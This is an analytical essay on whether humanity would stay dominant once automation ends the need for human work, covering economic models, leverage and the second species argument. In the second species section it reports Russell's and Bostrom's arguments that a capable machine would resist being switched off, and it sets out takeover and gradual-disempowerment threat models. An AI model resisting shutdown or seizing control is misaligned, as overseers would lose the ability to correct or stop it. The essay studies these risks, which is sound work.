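# Would humans remain the dominant species if their work were no longer needed?

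## The argument and the terms it uses

Humans are the dominant species on Earth in the sense that they usually get their way when they and another species want incompatible things. One explanation is human abilities, such as intelligence and large-scale cooperation. Another is that societies depend on human work. Farms, factories, armies and tax offices all need it, so anyone who wants to produce, fight or govern has to win or force the cooperation of many people. Machines that could do all of this work, including the thinking, would end that dependence. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) conclude that humans would then lose their position, either to a takeover or through gradual disempowerment, in which machines replace people step by step and people lose influence without anyone seizing power. Others expect people to stay in charge by voting and by owning and supervising the machines.

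The pessimistic case has four premises:

1. Humanity holds its position partly because production, force and government need human work.
2. Automation can bring that need close to zero.
3. A party that others no longer need loses leverage.
4. Neither ownership, votes and law nor oversight would protect humans as well as that need does.

If all four hold, continued human dominance becomes less likely.

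Leverage here means the ability to make another party worse off, either by withholding something it needs or by harming it directly. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* gives three examples: truck drivers can halt an economy by striking, police can stand back while a protest topples a government, and soldiers can mutiny. Even a ruler with great wealth and a large army may depend on people who can stop cooperating. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in an interview recorded by Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us".

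The argument depends largely on premise 4. Someone can accept the other three premises and still expect people to stay in control by owning the machines, by voting to tax them, or through oversight, which means monitoring, correcting and stopping them. Duvenaud concedes that he has no decisive explanation of why humans could not collect a small income from the machine economy forever, but he thinks they would be in a very vulnerable position.

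The premises also assume that someone's aims would conflict with those of humans. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) makes this condition explicit. Bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point, which is what it ends up with if the two sides fail to agree, and that can be less than it had before they met. In Mohseni's model, humans end up better off than before AI only if they have enough leverage over the AI or the AI has enough alignment, the degree to which it acts in the interests of the people it affects. An AI that could get everything it wanted without affecting anything humans have would leave them no worse off, even if it didn't need them. However, Mohseni measures human welfare, which the oldest version of the worry already distinguishes from dominance.

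### Butler and Christiano

On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the editor signed "Cellarius". Butler asked what would succeed humanity "in the supremacy of the earth" and answered that people were building their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves. He predicted that humans would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to humans. They would probably live better than before, because the machines would still need people to build, fuel and repair them. Butler ended with a call to destroy every machine at once, though his tone makes this hard to take at face value. He reworked the idea into the chapter "Book of the Machines" in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), according to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

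Butler's story fits the four premises badly, because in his letter people lose their supremacy while demand for their work is rising, as more of them spend their lives tending machines every day. They are treated kindly because they are useful, but their usefulness gives them no authority. Farmers likewise needed horses for centuries without horses having any authority over the farms. So the need for human work can be at most one of several reasons for human dominance, which is why premise 1 contains the word "partly".

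In *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of human-level AI arriving in his lifetime at more than one in five. He expected it to have three main effects: much faster economic growth, a steep fall in human wages, and a future no longer shaped by human values alone. Wages would fall because machines would eventually do everything as well as people do. People would then get their income mainly from owning some of the machines.

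Christiano bases his case for the loss of influence on the problem of management. He pictures some fraction of the world's 7 billion people supervising machines that do the mental work of 7 trillion employees, and later of 70 trillion. Firms might come to run themselves, pursuing aims that are useful to society along the way but that people find worthless in themselves. He rated the changes in growth and wages as relatively likely and, on balance, good for human welfare. He called the loss of influence more speculative, probably bad, and the change that coordination could most easily prevent.

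The essay is dated August 23, 2013 on the Effective Altruism website, but August 23, 2014 in a bibliography entry for the original blog post. The later year must be right, because the essay mentions that "Humans Need Not Apply", a video about automation, was circulating. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Bots already dominate the stock exchanges. Your job is next*, reported on August 17, 2014 that the video had appeared that Thursday.

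### Dominance over whom, and by whom

The word "dominance" covers at least three claims, and the argument supports some of them better than others.

*Dominance over animals* is humanity's present rank among living species. Humans could keep that rank even after superior machines arrived. In the future Butler describes, machines become the masters of humans, but nothing places other animals above humans.

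*Dominance over all rivals* is the ability of humans, taken together, to prevail over any other species or system when their aims conflict. "Dominance" without further qualification means this, including in the argument's conclusion. Humans could be dominant in this sense even if nearly everyone were powerless. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine able to do any work a human can) describes a society in which human labour has lost its market value and a "locked-in ruling caste" remains. If the members of that caste are human and the machines obey them, humans are still dominant, although most people have no say.

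*Broad control* means that most humans, rather than a few, share in deciding what happens. It can be absent even when machines play no part. Wiblin notes in introducing Duvenaud that ordinary people had almost no control over their governments for most of history. Humans were still the dominant species throughout that time.

Of the three claims, broad control is the strongest. It requires dominance over all rivals, because most humans cannot be in control of a world in which machines overrule them, and dominance over all rivals includes dominance over animals. The weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones, so after full automation, machines might outrank humans, a few humans might command machines that outrank everyone else, or humans in general might stay in charge without working.

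This matters for premise 1 because the usual examples of leverage concern people's power over other people. A truck drivers' strike can frighten a government, but it doesn't change humans' position relative to wolves. The evidence about strikes and mutinies alone therefore supports a claim about broad control. To support a claim about dominance over all rivals, the argument also needs the premise that machines could become the other party to the bargain, with aims of their own. Mohseni allows for both this case and the case where AI remains a tool. If it remains a tool, the other party is the group of people who control it, and alignment becomes a question of how much that group cares about everyone else.

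Whether machines gain power and whether humans lose it are separate questions. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power, then asks whether human disempowerment would follow. *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* points out that "dominated by AI" could also cover a borderline case in which humans stay in power but alter their brains until their intelligence counts as mostly artificial.

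### Four things that can shrink

"Labour going to zero" can mean that hours worked, labour's share of income, wages, or the need for human work falls to zero. These can change independently.

Hours worked can fall because people grow richer and prefer leisure, and a country on a three-day week may still depend completely on the work done in those three days. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay. The rest goes to the owners of capital and land. The labour share can fall even as workers earn more. If an economy grows from 100 to 300 units and total pay rises from 60 to 90, the labour share falls from 60 to 30 per cent, but the same workforce earns 50 per cent more.

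Wages are not a reliable measure of how much an economy needs its workers. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that pay could drop below what it costs to keep a person alive if a technology can replace workers in every task and production also requires scarce inputs that investment cannot quickly expand. In that scenario, wages and the need for human work are both low. But pay can also collapse when production would stop without the people receiving it. Mohseni shows that when an AI can buy an essential input from any of several identical human groups, the groups undercut one another until each receives only its disagreement payoff, however much the AI depends on the input. Christiano expected the people who still worked to do so mostly where customers value service by a human for its own sake, and such people could earn a living even though the wider economy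 would run without them.

The argument depends on the need for human work, meaning how much output, force or decision-making would be lost if humans stopped working. This includes the work of soldiers and officials as well as factory workers. The corresponding measure for AI systems is independence, the fraction of its full output that a system, or a population of systems, could produce without humans. If independence is 0.9, output would fall by a tenth if all humans stopped working. Economic statistics routinely cover hours, wages and the labour share, but these figures don't measure how much would be lost without human work.

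Even if human work were not needed at all, humans might or might not remain in charge. A population could retire entirely and leave loyal machines to farm, build, guard and keep the accounts, so that a strike would be meaningless. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course, together with any realistic means of restoring it. They note that people might survive and prosper in that state. They also hold that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since humans may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the systems, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Two retired populations could thus live identical days even though only one of them could change the arrangement if it tried.

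### Less likely than what?

The conclusion is a comparison, so it depends on which alternative we choose. The claim is easy to believe if the alternative is a world that never builds machines able to do everything. But the two worlds would differ in many ways, any of which might endanger human dominance, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of no longer needing human work. A sharper comparison is between two worlds with equally capable machines, only one of which still needs human work. If humans are less secure in the world that doesn't need their work, the fall in labour is itself a cause of their loss of dominance. If they are equally insecure in both, vanishing jobs are only a sign that machines have become capable enough to take over.

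Several arguments for the pessimistic conclusion never mention employment. The second species argument holds that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so machines with abilities superior to ours would dominate humans. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists it beside another called "loss of control via inferiority", in which AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, people hand most decisions to them, and humans thereby lose control of the future. The list includes Christiano among those who have discussed this second argument favourably. In his essay, falling wages and the loss of influence both result from machines outdoing people at every task, including making decisions, so falling wages are a sign of the machines' superiority and not the cause of the loss of influence. The list also records the objection that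 people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many decisions in carrying out their will.

Mohseni's model gives some support to the causal reading. It divides one unit of resources between humans and an AI. The AI's independence is *θ*, and *h* is the share of resources humans must receive to be as well off as before AI. Human cooperation is worth a fraction 1 − *θ* of the AI's full output, so an AI with no concern for humans would give up at most that fraction of the resources to obtain it. Exchange alone can keep humans at their old level only while *h* is smaller than 1 − *θ*. If humans need a fifth of the resources, the limit comes when independence reaches 0.8. With *h* and *θ* held fixed, the AI's capability, meaning its output per unit of resources, does not affect this condition, because greater capability multiplies what the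 AI gains from cooperating and what it could make alone by the same factor.

Capability re-enters the argument through the other source of leverage, the costs humans can impose. Mohseni measures these as a fraction, *γ*, of what the AI could produce at full productivity, and the condition for humans to keep their old level becomes *h* < 1 − *θ* + *γ*. A threat to destroy a fixed amount of output becomes a smaller fraction as total output grows, so humans could lose this protection even while all of them still had jobs. The model therefore treats the loss of need for human work and the rise in AI capability as separate causes of human weakness. Mohseni assumes explicitly, but does not derive, that the two happen together, with the AI becoming more independent as it becomes more capable. New tasks for humans might keep appearing, in which case the AI's dependence on them need not end.

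The distinction affects which policies would work. Suppose a government required a human operator in every power station and data centre. If the machines could run the plant without the operators, the rule would protect hours and wages, but human work would still not be needed. The rule would therefore restore no leverage, even if losing that need does cause humans to lose their position. Operators would have leverage if the plant stopped when they refused to work, at least over machines or owners unable to compel or replace them. If falling labour is merely a sign rather than a cause, neither version of the rule would do much good, and effort should go to alignment and to limits on what machines can do.

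Which reading is right may also depend on whose control is at stake. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes published in 2025, accepts that states lose a reason to serve citizens whose labour has no economic value, and that power could gather in the hands of capital owners, executives and officials. It finds little reason to expect those few to lose power in turn unless the machines are misaligned, since people who earn no wages can still own capital and collect its returns. It gives a rough guess that all humans losing power despite successful technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. That figure rests on a couple of days' reading and deserves little weight, but the reasoning behind it is sound as far as it goes. A small group with obedient machines would not need other people's work, and so would not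 need their consent. Most people could therefore plausibly lose control because their work is no longer needed, but something else would have to go wrong for the machines to displace the small group too.

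## What human dominance over other species rests on

Premise 1 is easiest to test on human dominance over other animals, because that dominance already exists and researchers have measured parts of it. Humans make up 36 per cent of the world's roughly 1.1 billion tonnes of mammals, their livestock and pets 59 per cent, and wild mammals 5 per cent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Farmed pigs weigh as much as all whales, dolphins, seals and sea otters combined, and dogs weigh as much as all the wild mammals on land.

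The wild share is the least certain of these figures. Critics extrapolated from local population densities and estimated 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, more than double what the percentages above imply for all wild land mammals. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) respond in *Reply to Santini et al* that this method produces implausibly large populations. The dispute hardly matters here because, even by the critics' estimate, those 158 species and all marine mammals together would make up less than a tenth of the total.

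Farmland covers 4.8 billion hectares, more than a third of all land, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Land statistics 2001–2023. Global, regional and country trends* (2025). A third of this farmland is cropland and the rest is pasture. Farming takes up 44 per cent of the land that isn't glacier, desert or otherwise barren, up from less than 4 per cent a thousand years ago, according to Our World in Data's *Half of the world's habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024).

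Weight and area are only signs of who prevails when aims conflict. Cattle make up 38 per cent of mammal biomass, slightly more than people do, but people decide how many cattle there are, where they live and when they die. Whales are a clearer case of conflicting aims, and they had little influence on people's decisions to start hunting them or to stop. Marine mammals together weighed about 130 million tonnes in 1850 and weigh about 40 million now, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), which attributes the decline to industrial hunting, mainly in the mid-twentieth century. Governments banned the commercial hunting of great whales about 40 years ago, and the populations have recovered only partly.

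### Minds, groups, culture and work

Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, explains human success mainly by intelligence. Plants and animals have fixed, evolved defences, such as poison or speed, and people overcome them by reasoning, for example by building weapons and traps, driving game in groups and detoxifying plants. Pinker treats this intelligence as an adaptation to a way of life that depends on knowledge and cooperation.

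Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that humans may be smarter than other animals, but that no individual is smart enough to work out how to live in even one habitat. People survive because they inherit tools and local knowledge. Boyd, in *Culture*, illustrates this with John Franklin's 1845 expedition to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the expedition for two winters, and all 129 men died, mostly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where the Central Inuit have raised children for at least 700 years. Franklin's men were presumably as intelligent as the Inuit, but they didn't know how to find food there.

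As people pass knowledge down the generations, their behaviour can become more sophisticated than anything one person, however intelligent, could devise in a lifetime without learning from others. Cumulative cultural evolution begins at this point, according to *Cultural evolution* (2015). For example, people soak and toast bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide, to make it edible. The amounts of cyanide that cause harm over many years are too small to taste. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* cites this processing as a practice that people have to keep up even when they can't work out a reason for it themselves.

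Knowledge also depends on a group large and sociable enough to maintain it. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, trace human culture to the hunter-gatherer way of life, in which people divide up tasks, move often between camps, and live and cooperate with non-relatives. In their account, teaching and faithful copying evolved as adaptations to that kind of society.

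Intelligence and culture are more compatible as explanations than they seem. Miu and Morgan (2020), in *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves*, simulated populations of learners on tasks of varying difficulty. On hard tasks, the best results came from highly intelligent individuals who rarely invented anything and mostly recombined what others already knew. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* concludes that social learning cannot become established where individuals know too little, because their behaviour then gives others nothing reliable to copy. Simulations can show that intelligence and culture could depend on each other in this way, but not how much each contributed in human history.

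Changes over the last 10,000 years are some evidence that individual intelligence does not explain the current extent of human dominance. Our World in Data puts the biomass of land mammals, including humans and livestock, at about 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago and 250 million in 1850, and it has roughly quadrupled since then. Human brains cannot have improved nearly that fast. Over that period, people cleared land, bred more productive crops and used fossil fuels to make fertiliser. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* points out that the oldest estimates are shaky, but the growth since 1850 does not depend on them.

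All of this took work. People who know how to detoxify manioc still have to soak and toast it before they can eat it safely. Intelligence, cooperation and culture determine what people can do, but people have to work to do it. So human dominance over animals rests partly on human work.

Humans dominate other animals through work that the animals don't need. They prevail over wolves, for example, by fencing, clearing land and shooting, and the wolves would be better off if humans went on strike. Truck drivers, by contrast, have leverage over a government because the government needs their work. The literal version of premise 1 is therefore true for a different reason from the one that makes strikes and mutinies effective.

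### The second species argument

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) sets out the argument in three premises:

1. Humans dominate other animals, for example in conflicts over land, mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
2. If another "species" with greater cognitive abilities than ours appears, control of the future will pass out of human hands, and most of what would have made that future valuable will be lost.
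3. AI will be such a "species".

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy once much more intelligent machines exist. Campanella (2024) dates the split between the human and gorilla lines to around ten million years ago. Humans then developed much bigger brains, and gorillas' survival now depends on what humans allow.

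According to a Cato Institute review of the book, Russell does not expect humans to succeed in switching the machines off, because a machine that is off cannot complete its objective, so almost any objective gives it a reason to prevent a shutdown. In a 2015 passage that AI Impacts quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks why chimpanzees never flicked humanity's off switch. He answers that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, which a superintelligent machine would do much better.

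The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes the argument as an intuition pump but calls it "very far from airtight logic". One gap is that a more capable species need not want anything that conflicts with what humans want. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, fills this gap by adding premises about goals. In his version, people build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, and these AIs autonomously pursue large-scale goals that conflict with human ones. As a result, the AIs gain control of humanity's future. Ngo is most confident that people will build such intelligent AIs and least confident that the AIs will pursue large-scale goals. He adds that humans owe their success to a relentless drive to survive as well as to intelligence, and it is unclear whether machines would have a similar drive.

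Humans never relied on the work of gorillas, so gorillas cannot have lost their position by ceasing to be useful. Humans use cattle, and farmers once needed horses, but neither animal has had power over humans. If the analogy with animals holds, superior machines could dominate people whose work they still needed. The gorilla problem is therefore a reason to think that human dominance is at risk, but not evidence that the risk comes from the loss of work.

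#### Objections

AI Impacts also records several objections, including that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to dominate them. This is a counterexample to the rule that more intelligent species always dominate less intelligent ones. It does not refute the narrower claim that intelligence brings dominance once a species can use it to make tools and shared plans. Humans can design a beetle trap and teach other humans to build it, which elephants cannot do. However, humans are the only living species that does this on a large scale, so the narrower claim generalises from a single case.

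Anyone who argues that more capable machines could dominate humans has to say which abilities matter, because calculators do arithmetic better than any person but have no power over people. Ngo picks out the tasks by which humans maintain and exert control. Plausible examples are designing weapons, running supply lines and organising large groups of people, all of which people do as jobs today. A machine that did all of these better than humans might be able to overpower them, and it could also replace them at work. Calculators also have no aims that could conflict with anyone's, so they are not a counterexample to an argument about machines that do.

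The objection from culture is more serious. If humans owe their success to knowledge built up over many generations, then a single machine with superhuman intelligence might be as helpless as Franklin's men were in the Arctic. That makes it hard to believe that one brilliant machine could start from nothing and outwit the world. The objection is weaker if many AI systems learn from human culture and from each other, and Ngo expects copying and cultural learning among AIs to be important. The version of the argument in AI Impacts' list of ten also attributes human dominance to "cognitive and coordination abilities", which concedes part of the objection. Even with that knowledge, AI systems would depend heavily on people until they took over the tools, factories and organisations that people now run.

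Finally, powerful countries control weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonised countries have eventually become independent. This is a good reply to the claim that a weaker group must go extinct, but it doesn't show that the group would avoid being dominated, because the colonisers did control the colonies until independence. The end of colonial rule does show that dominance can be temporary. But rulers and ruled were equally human, so we can learn little from this example about a gap in ability like the one between humans and gorillas.

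### If everyone stopped working

If everyone stopped working tomorrow and no machines could work by themselves, people would still have their intelligence and their libraries, but nobody would drive the tractors, feed the animals in the sheds or deliver food to the cities. If people also stopped gathering food, nearly everyone would be dead within months.

Suppose instead that people could still forage for themselves. Our World in Data reports a total human weight of 398 million tonnes, more than four times its estimate for all land mammals 10,000 years ago. Even if that older estimate is several times too low, wild land could feed only a small part of today's population. Human dominance would collapse, although no other species would take humanity's place. The survivors could not defend most of today's farmland against animals, even if wildlife took decades to return in numbers, as whales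 have. Intelligence and culture would not keep humans dominant without work.

If machines took over all human work and were loyal, meaning that they did what people in general wanted, farms would keep producing and wolves would face the same fences. Humans' ability to prevail over animals might even grow, because machines could work in places where few people want to. Williams (2020) classed 42 per cent of the world's land as relatively free of direct human disturbance in 2013. People might choose to leave that land alone. Dominance also doesn't have to grow with the area people use. FAO reports that farmland shrank by about 2 per cent between 2001 and 2023, while the value of production per hectare rose by more than 60 per cent.

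A partial version of this second case has already happened. Researchers at the Weizmann Institute of Science multiplied the total weight of each group of animals by the distance it travels in a year, and the figure for humans was 40 times that for all wild land mammals, birds and arthropods combined. About 65 per cent of human movement was by car or motorbike and 20 per cent was on foot or by bicycle. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* estimates that the figure for wild land animals is uncertain by about threefold, which is far too little to close the gap. Engines took over much of the physical effort behind human dominance, and that dominance increased. But engines still need drivers, mechanics and oil workers, so this history doesn't show what would happen if machines needed nobody.

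If humans stopped working, their dominance over other animals would collapse unless machines did the work instead. Work is therefore a means of exerting dominance, and its loss matters only if the machines that replace it can refuse human instructions or serve only some people. Machines that refused could overrule everyone, and machines that served only a few owners would leave most people dependent on those owners' goodwill.

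People could respond to either outcome by going back to work, if they still knew how and could get land and tools. This would become harder with time. *Cultural evolution* observes that no individual could recreate the world we live in. People who no longer farm, build or repair anything also have little reason to teach their children how. After a few generations, a retired population that lost the use of its machines could end up much like Franklin's men, surrounded by resources it did not know how to use.

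## Whether the need for human work can fall to zero

Machines have been taking over human tasks for two centuries, yet average wages have risen. The usual explanation is that a machine replaces the people who did its task but makes other people's work more valuable, because most production needs many tasks done together. Cheap machine-made cloth, for example, gave tailors more to sew. According to Premise 2, machines could eventually take over so many tasks that the economy would lose little if people stopped working.

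### How wages could rise and then collapse

The economist Robin Hanson puts both effects into a standard growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Output depends on labour, ordinary computers and all other capital, and labour includes both human workers and any machines intelligent enough to replace them. At first these machines are unprofitable, so nobody builds them. Ordinary computers get cheaper, output grows, and wages grow in proportion to output per person. Once intelligent machines become cheap enough to be profitable, investors build them in large numbers. Since a person can't charge more than a machine that does the same job, wages then fall as fast as the price of computers, which Hanson assumes halves every two years. With parameters he calls conservative, annual growth jumps from 4.3 to 45 per cent. The incomes of people who own a constant share of the capital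 could rise rapidly, but wages might fall below what it costs to stay alive.

In the simplest version of this model, machines become able to replace workers in every job at the same moment. Korinek and Suh (2024) examine the approach to that moment in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and automation proceeds from the least demanding tasks to the most. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of any one limits total output. Each newly automated task raises output but also crowds workers into fewer tasks, so wages rise at first and fall later. In one example, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of the tasks and soon afterwards fall by about 85 per cent. They reach their lowest level when machines can do 91 per cent. From then on, a unit of labour earns no more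 than a unit of capital.

At that point, only humans can still do the other 9 per cent. In this model, total output falls to zero if any fixed share of the tasks goes undone, so if all humans stopped working, all production would stop, even though their pay had already collapsed.

Saving can reverse the fall in wages. Automation makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it, and once capital is plentiful enough, workers become scarce again. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of harder tasks, wages collapse and then recover. If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, and enough of them are very complex, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, machines reach it in finite time and wages collapse no matter how much people save. One reason to expect a limit is that the human brain has finite computing power.

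*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that machines will be able to do every task with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. In the simplest case, output approaches *A* × (*Q* + *C*), where *Q* is the computing available, *C* is the computing needed to reproduce everything human workers do, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing. Each worker earns the value of the computing that their work saves. Wages stay above zero but stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero as *Q* grows.

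In such an economy, the labour share measures the need for human work. If everyone stopped working, output would fall by the fraction *C*/(*Q* + *C*), which is the share of income that workers receive. Restrepo contrasts this with the present, when the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working.

His figures also give a rough idea of how much computing capacity would have to grow. He puts the economy's peak capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, based on a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. The economy's capacity would have to double about 16 times to match 8 billion brains at the lower estimate and about 23 times at the higher one, and the labour share would approach zero only after further growth. But a machine might need much more or much less computing than a brain to do the same work, so these figures are a weak guide to when human work would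 stop being needed.

Even if wages collapse, workers as a group may not end up poorer than they would be in a world without AI. If computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs, some workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so a competitive market has to pay workers at least that much in total. The same holds in Korinek and Suh's model, where wages under full automation equal wages with no automation, for a given level of technology. Wages in the model collapse only from the higher level they reached under partial automation. Today's workers could still lose a lot, because much of what they earn is due to past automation.

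### Comparative advantage

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at everything but argues that most people could still have good jobs. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that a party worse at everything can still gain from trade by doing what it is least bad at. Suppose an AI doctor produces 1,000 dollars of value in an hour and a human doctor produces 200. If the same computing power could produce 2,000 dollars in electrical engineering, using it for medicine wastes 1,000 dollars, so it is better to leave the patient to the human doctor. The argument works as long as something limits the amount of AI without limiting people. Smith suggests computing power, which human brains and muscles don't use.

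The argument shows that people would have something useful to do, but their pay depends on the price of computing. Suppose a machine can do an hour of gardening as well as a human gardener, and the computing it uses could earn 1,000 dollars elsewhere. Anyone who uses the machine gives up 1,000 dollars, so the gardener can charge up to 1,000 dollars an hour, if the customer values the garden that much. If data centres multiply until the same computing costs 1 dollar, the gardener can charge at most 1 dollar. Gardening may still be the work at which the gardener compares best with machines, but it no longer pays enough to live on.

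Smith replies to this objection that no amount of computing would make comparative advantage irrelevant, because more AI makes society richer, richer people demand more, and the best uses of AI become even more valuable. But the ceiling on the gardener's wage depends on the least valuable use that still gets computing, because that is the use someone would give up to run the gardening machine. If firms fill the best uses first, each further unit of computing goes to something worth less. In Restrepo's model, when computing is what holds automation back, its value falls steadily and then levels off above zero. Technical progress could raise it again. In an extension where AI also does scientific research, each unit of computing produces more over time, so a worker who saves a unit should also earn more.

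Restrepo also explains why people and machines would not settle into separate specialities. If machines did some essential tasks and people did others, the machines' output would keep growing while the people's stayed fixed. It would then be profitable to use some computing for the people's tasks as well. This is consistent with trade theory, in which a very large country may produce both goods itself and set their relative price.

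*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* argues more generally that the principle of comparative advantage depends on simplifying assumptions, which fail in circumstances very different from those it was made for. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the narrower and more useful point that the principle doesn't predict how many jobs there will be or what they will pay.

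Even if Smith is right about pay, his argument doesn't show that the economy would need people. A customer who pays the gardener 1,000 dollars an hour could switch to a machine at the same price at any time. If the supply of computing were vast compared with the workforce, replacing everyone would cost only a small part of total output. People could therefore have full employment and high wages while the need for their work was close to zero.

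### Competition for energy and land

Smith makes an exception to his argument. People don't need computing power, but both they and data centres need energy. If firms could turn ever more energy into ever more computing, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or food. He cites the precedent of the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households sometimes go short.

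He doubts this will happen. The cost of a chip plant doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making computing hard to expand. He also expects most governments to step in if people's lives were at stake. When he republished the essay in 2026, he added that he favours some legal limit on data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the energy and land people need.

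According to Epoch AI's essay on wages below subsistence, land and energy are the inputs that stay scarce in the long run. Capital can grow along with the number of machine workers, but land cannot, so each worker, human or machine, has less land to work with. In the standard production formula, how far wages fall depends on land's exponent, which measures how much output responds to land. With an exponent of 0.1, multiplying both labour and capital by 1,000 cuts wages in half.

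A halving after a thousandfold expansion is a slow decline that modest technical progress would offset. According to the essay, wages could therefore hold up or rise for many years after AGI. Its pessimism rests on the claim that technical progress must end. Productivity growth of only 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress stops, further growth in the number of machines pushes wages down. In the past, wages could not stay below what a person needs to survive, because workers would starve and become scarce. With AI, the floor is what a machine needs to keep running, which could be much less.

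The essay gives a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These are guesses, not results from the model, and the argument about the limits of technology supports the longer forecast much better than the shorter one. A crash in wages within 20 years would more likely come from AI multiplying faster than the railways, factories and other equipment that workers use.

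Restrepo's reassurance about total wages also fails if land or energy is scarce, because workers in a zone without AI would have to outbid the people running the machines for it. He adds that AI should help expand the supply of such inputs, which would limit the harm to wages.

### Work that might stay human

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless that work also grows or becomes ever more valuable. His examples include producing food and energy, logistics, science, decision-making, policing and defence. Other work is supplementary, meaning that the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. He suggests this includes the arts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges. In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them, and only supplementary work can remain exclusively human.

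This result depends on machines being able to do every task with a finite amount of computing. If even one bottleneck task remained beyond them, the people who could do it would become more valuable as the rest of the economy grew. But the economy might need only a few such people. When Korinek and Suh allow for differences in skill, they find that a shrinking group of "superstar" workers could earn ever more while automation devalues the labour of most others. Supervising the machines might be a lasting bottleneck, if people turn out to be able to do it.

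People might also stay needed because new tasks keep appearing. Smith points out that "dance therapist" was not a job in 1950, and economists have often observed that innovation creates work as well as destroying it. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Prompt engineers, who write instructions for AI systems, decide what output they want, write a first attempt, read the result and judge whether to try again. People could do all of these things long before such systems existed. If machines had all the basic abilities, they could do a new job as soon as somebody thought of it. The history of new jobs is therefore good evidence only about machines that lack some human abilities.

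Customers may also value human service for its own sake. Hanson finds that if people spend a constant share of total output on services that only humans can provide, wages rise with the economy even after intelligent machines arrive. If that share is 5 per cent, the economy in his example doubles every 27 months, compared with 18 months when there are no such jobs. Restrepo doubts that customers would still choose humans if machines were sufficiently better. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch. The preference seems safer for live music, which an economy can do without, than for medicine.

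Societies could also reserve some jobs for humans by law or custom, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. Korinek and Suh find that enough reserved jobs would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. They also find that slowing automation could bring workers large gains but would reduce output by a growing fraction. However, reserved jobs, like compulsory operators in power stations, protect workers only as long as the rule stays in force.

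### Financing further automation

Workers' savings help pay for new machines, so automation that cuts wages quickly may reduce the income that finances it. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation stops depending on workers' savings. They treat AI as "artificial labour", which does people's work but can be owned and multiplied by investors like capital. Automation reaches "breakaway" when the savings from capital and artificial labour are enough to maintain the machines and pay for further automation.

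In their model, adding artificial labour always increases the savings available without workers. This lowers workers' total income if machines substitute easily for people and raises it if they don't. Automation can strengthen breakaway while reducing output if it shifts enough income from workers to owners. Investors who expect wages to shrink may start to reduce their reliance on workers' savings while those savings are still worth having.

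Breakaway concerns only money, and Edhan and Hellman distinguish it from the technical ability of machines to reproduce themselves. The owners of an economy past breakaway could pay for all further automation without workers' savings, but they might still need human technicians in every chip plant to carry it out.

### How far automation has gone

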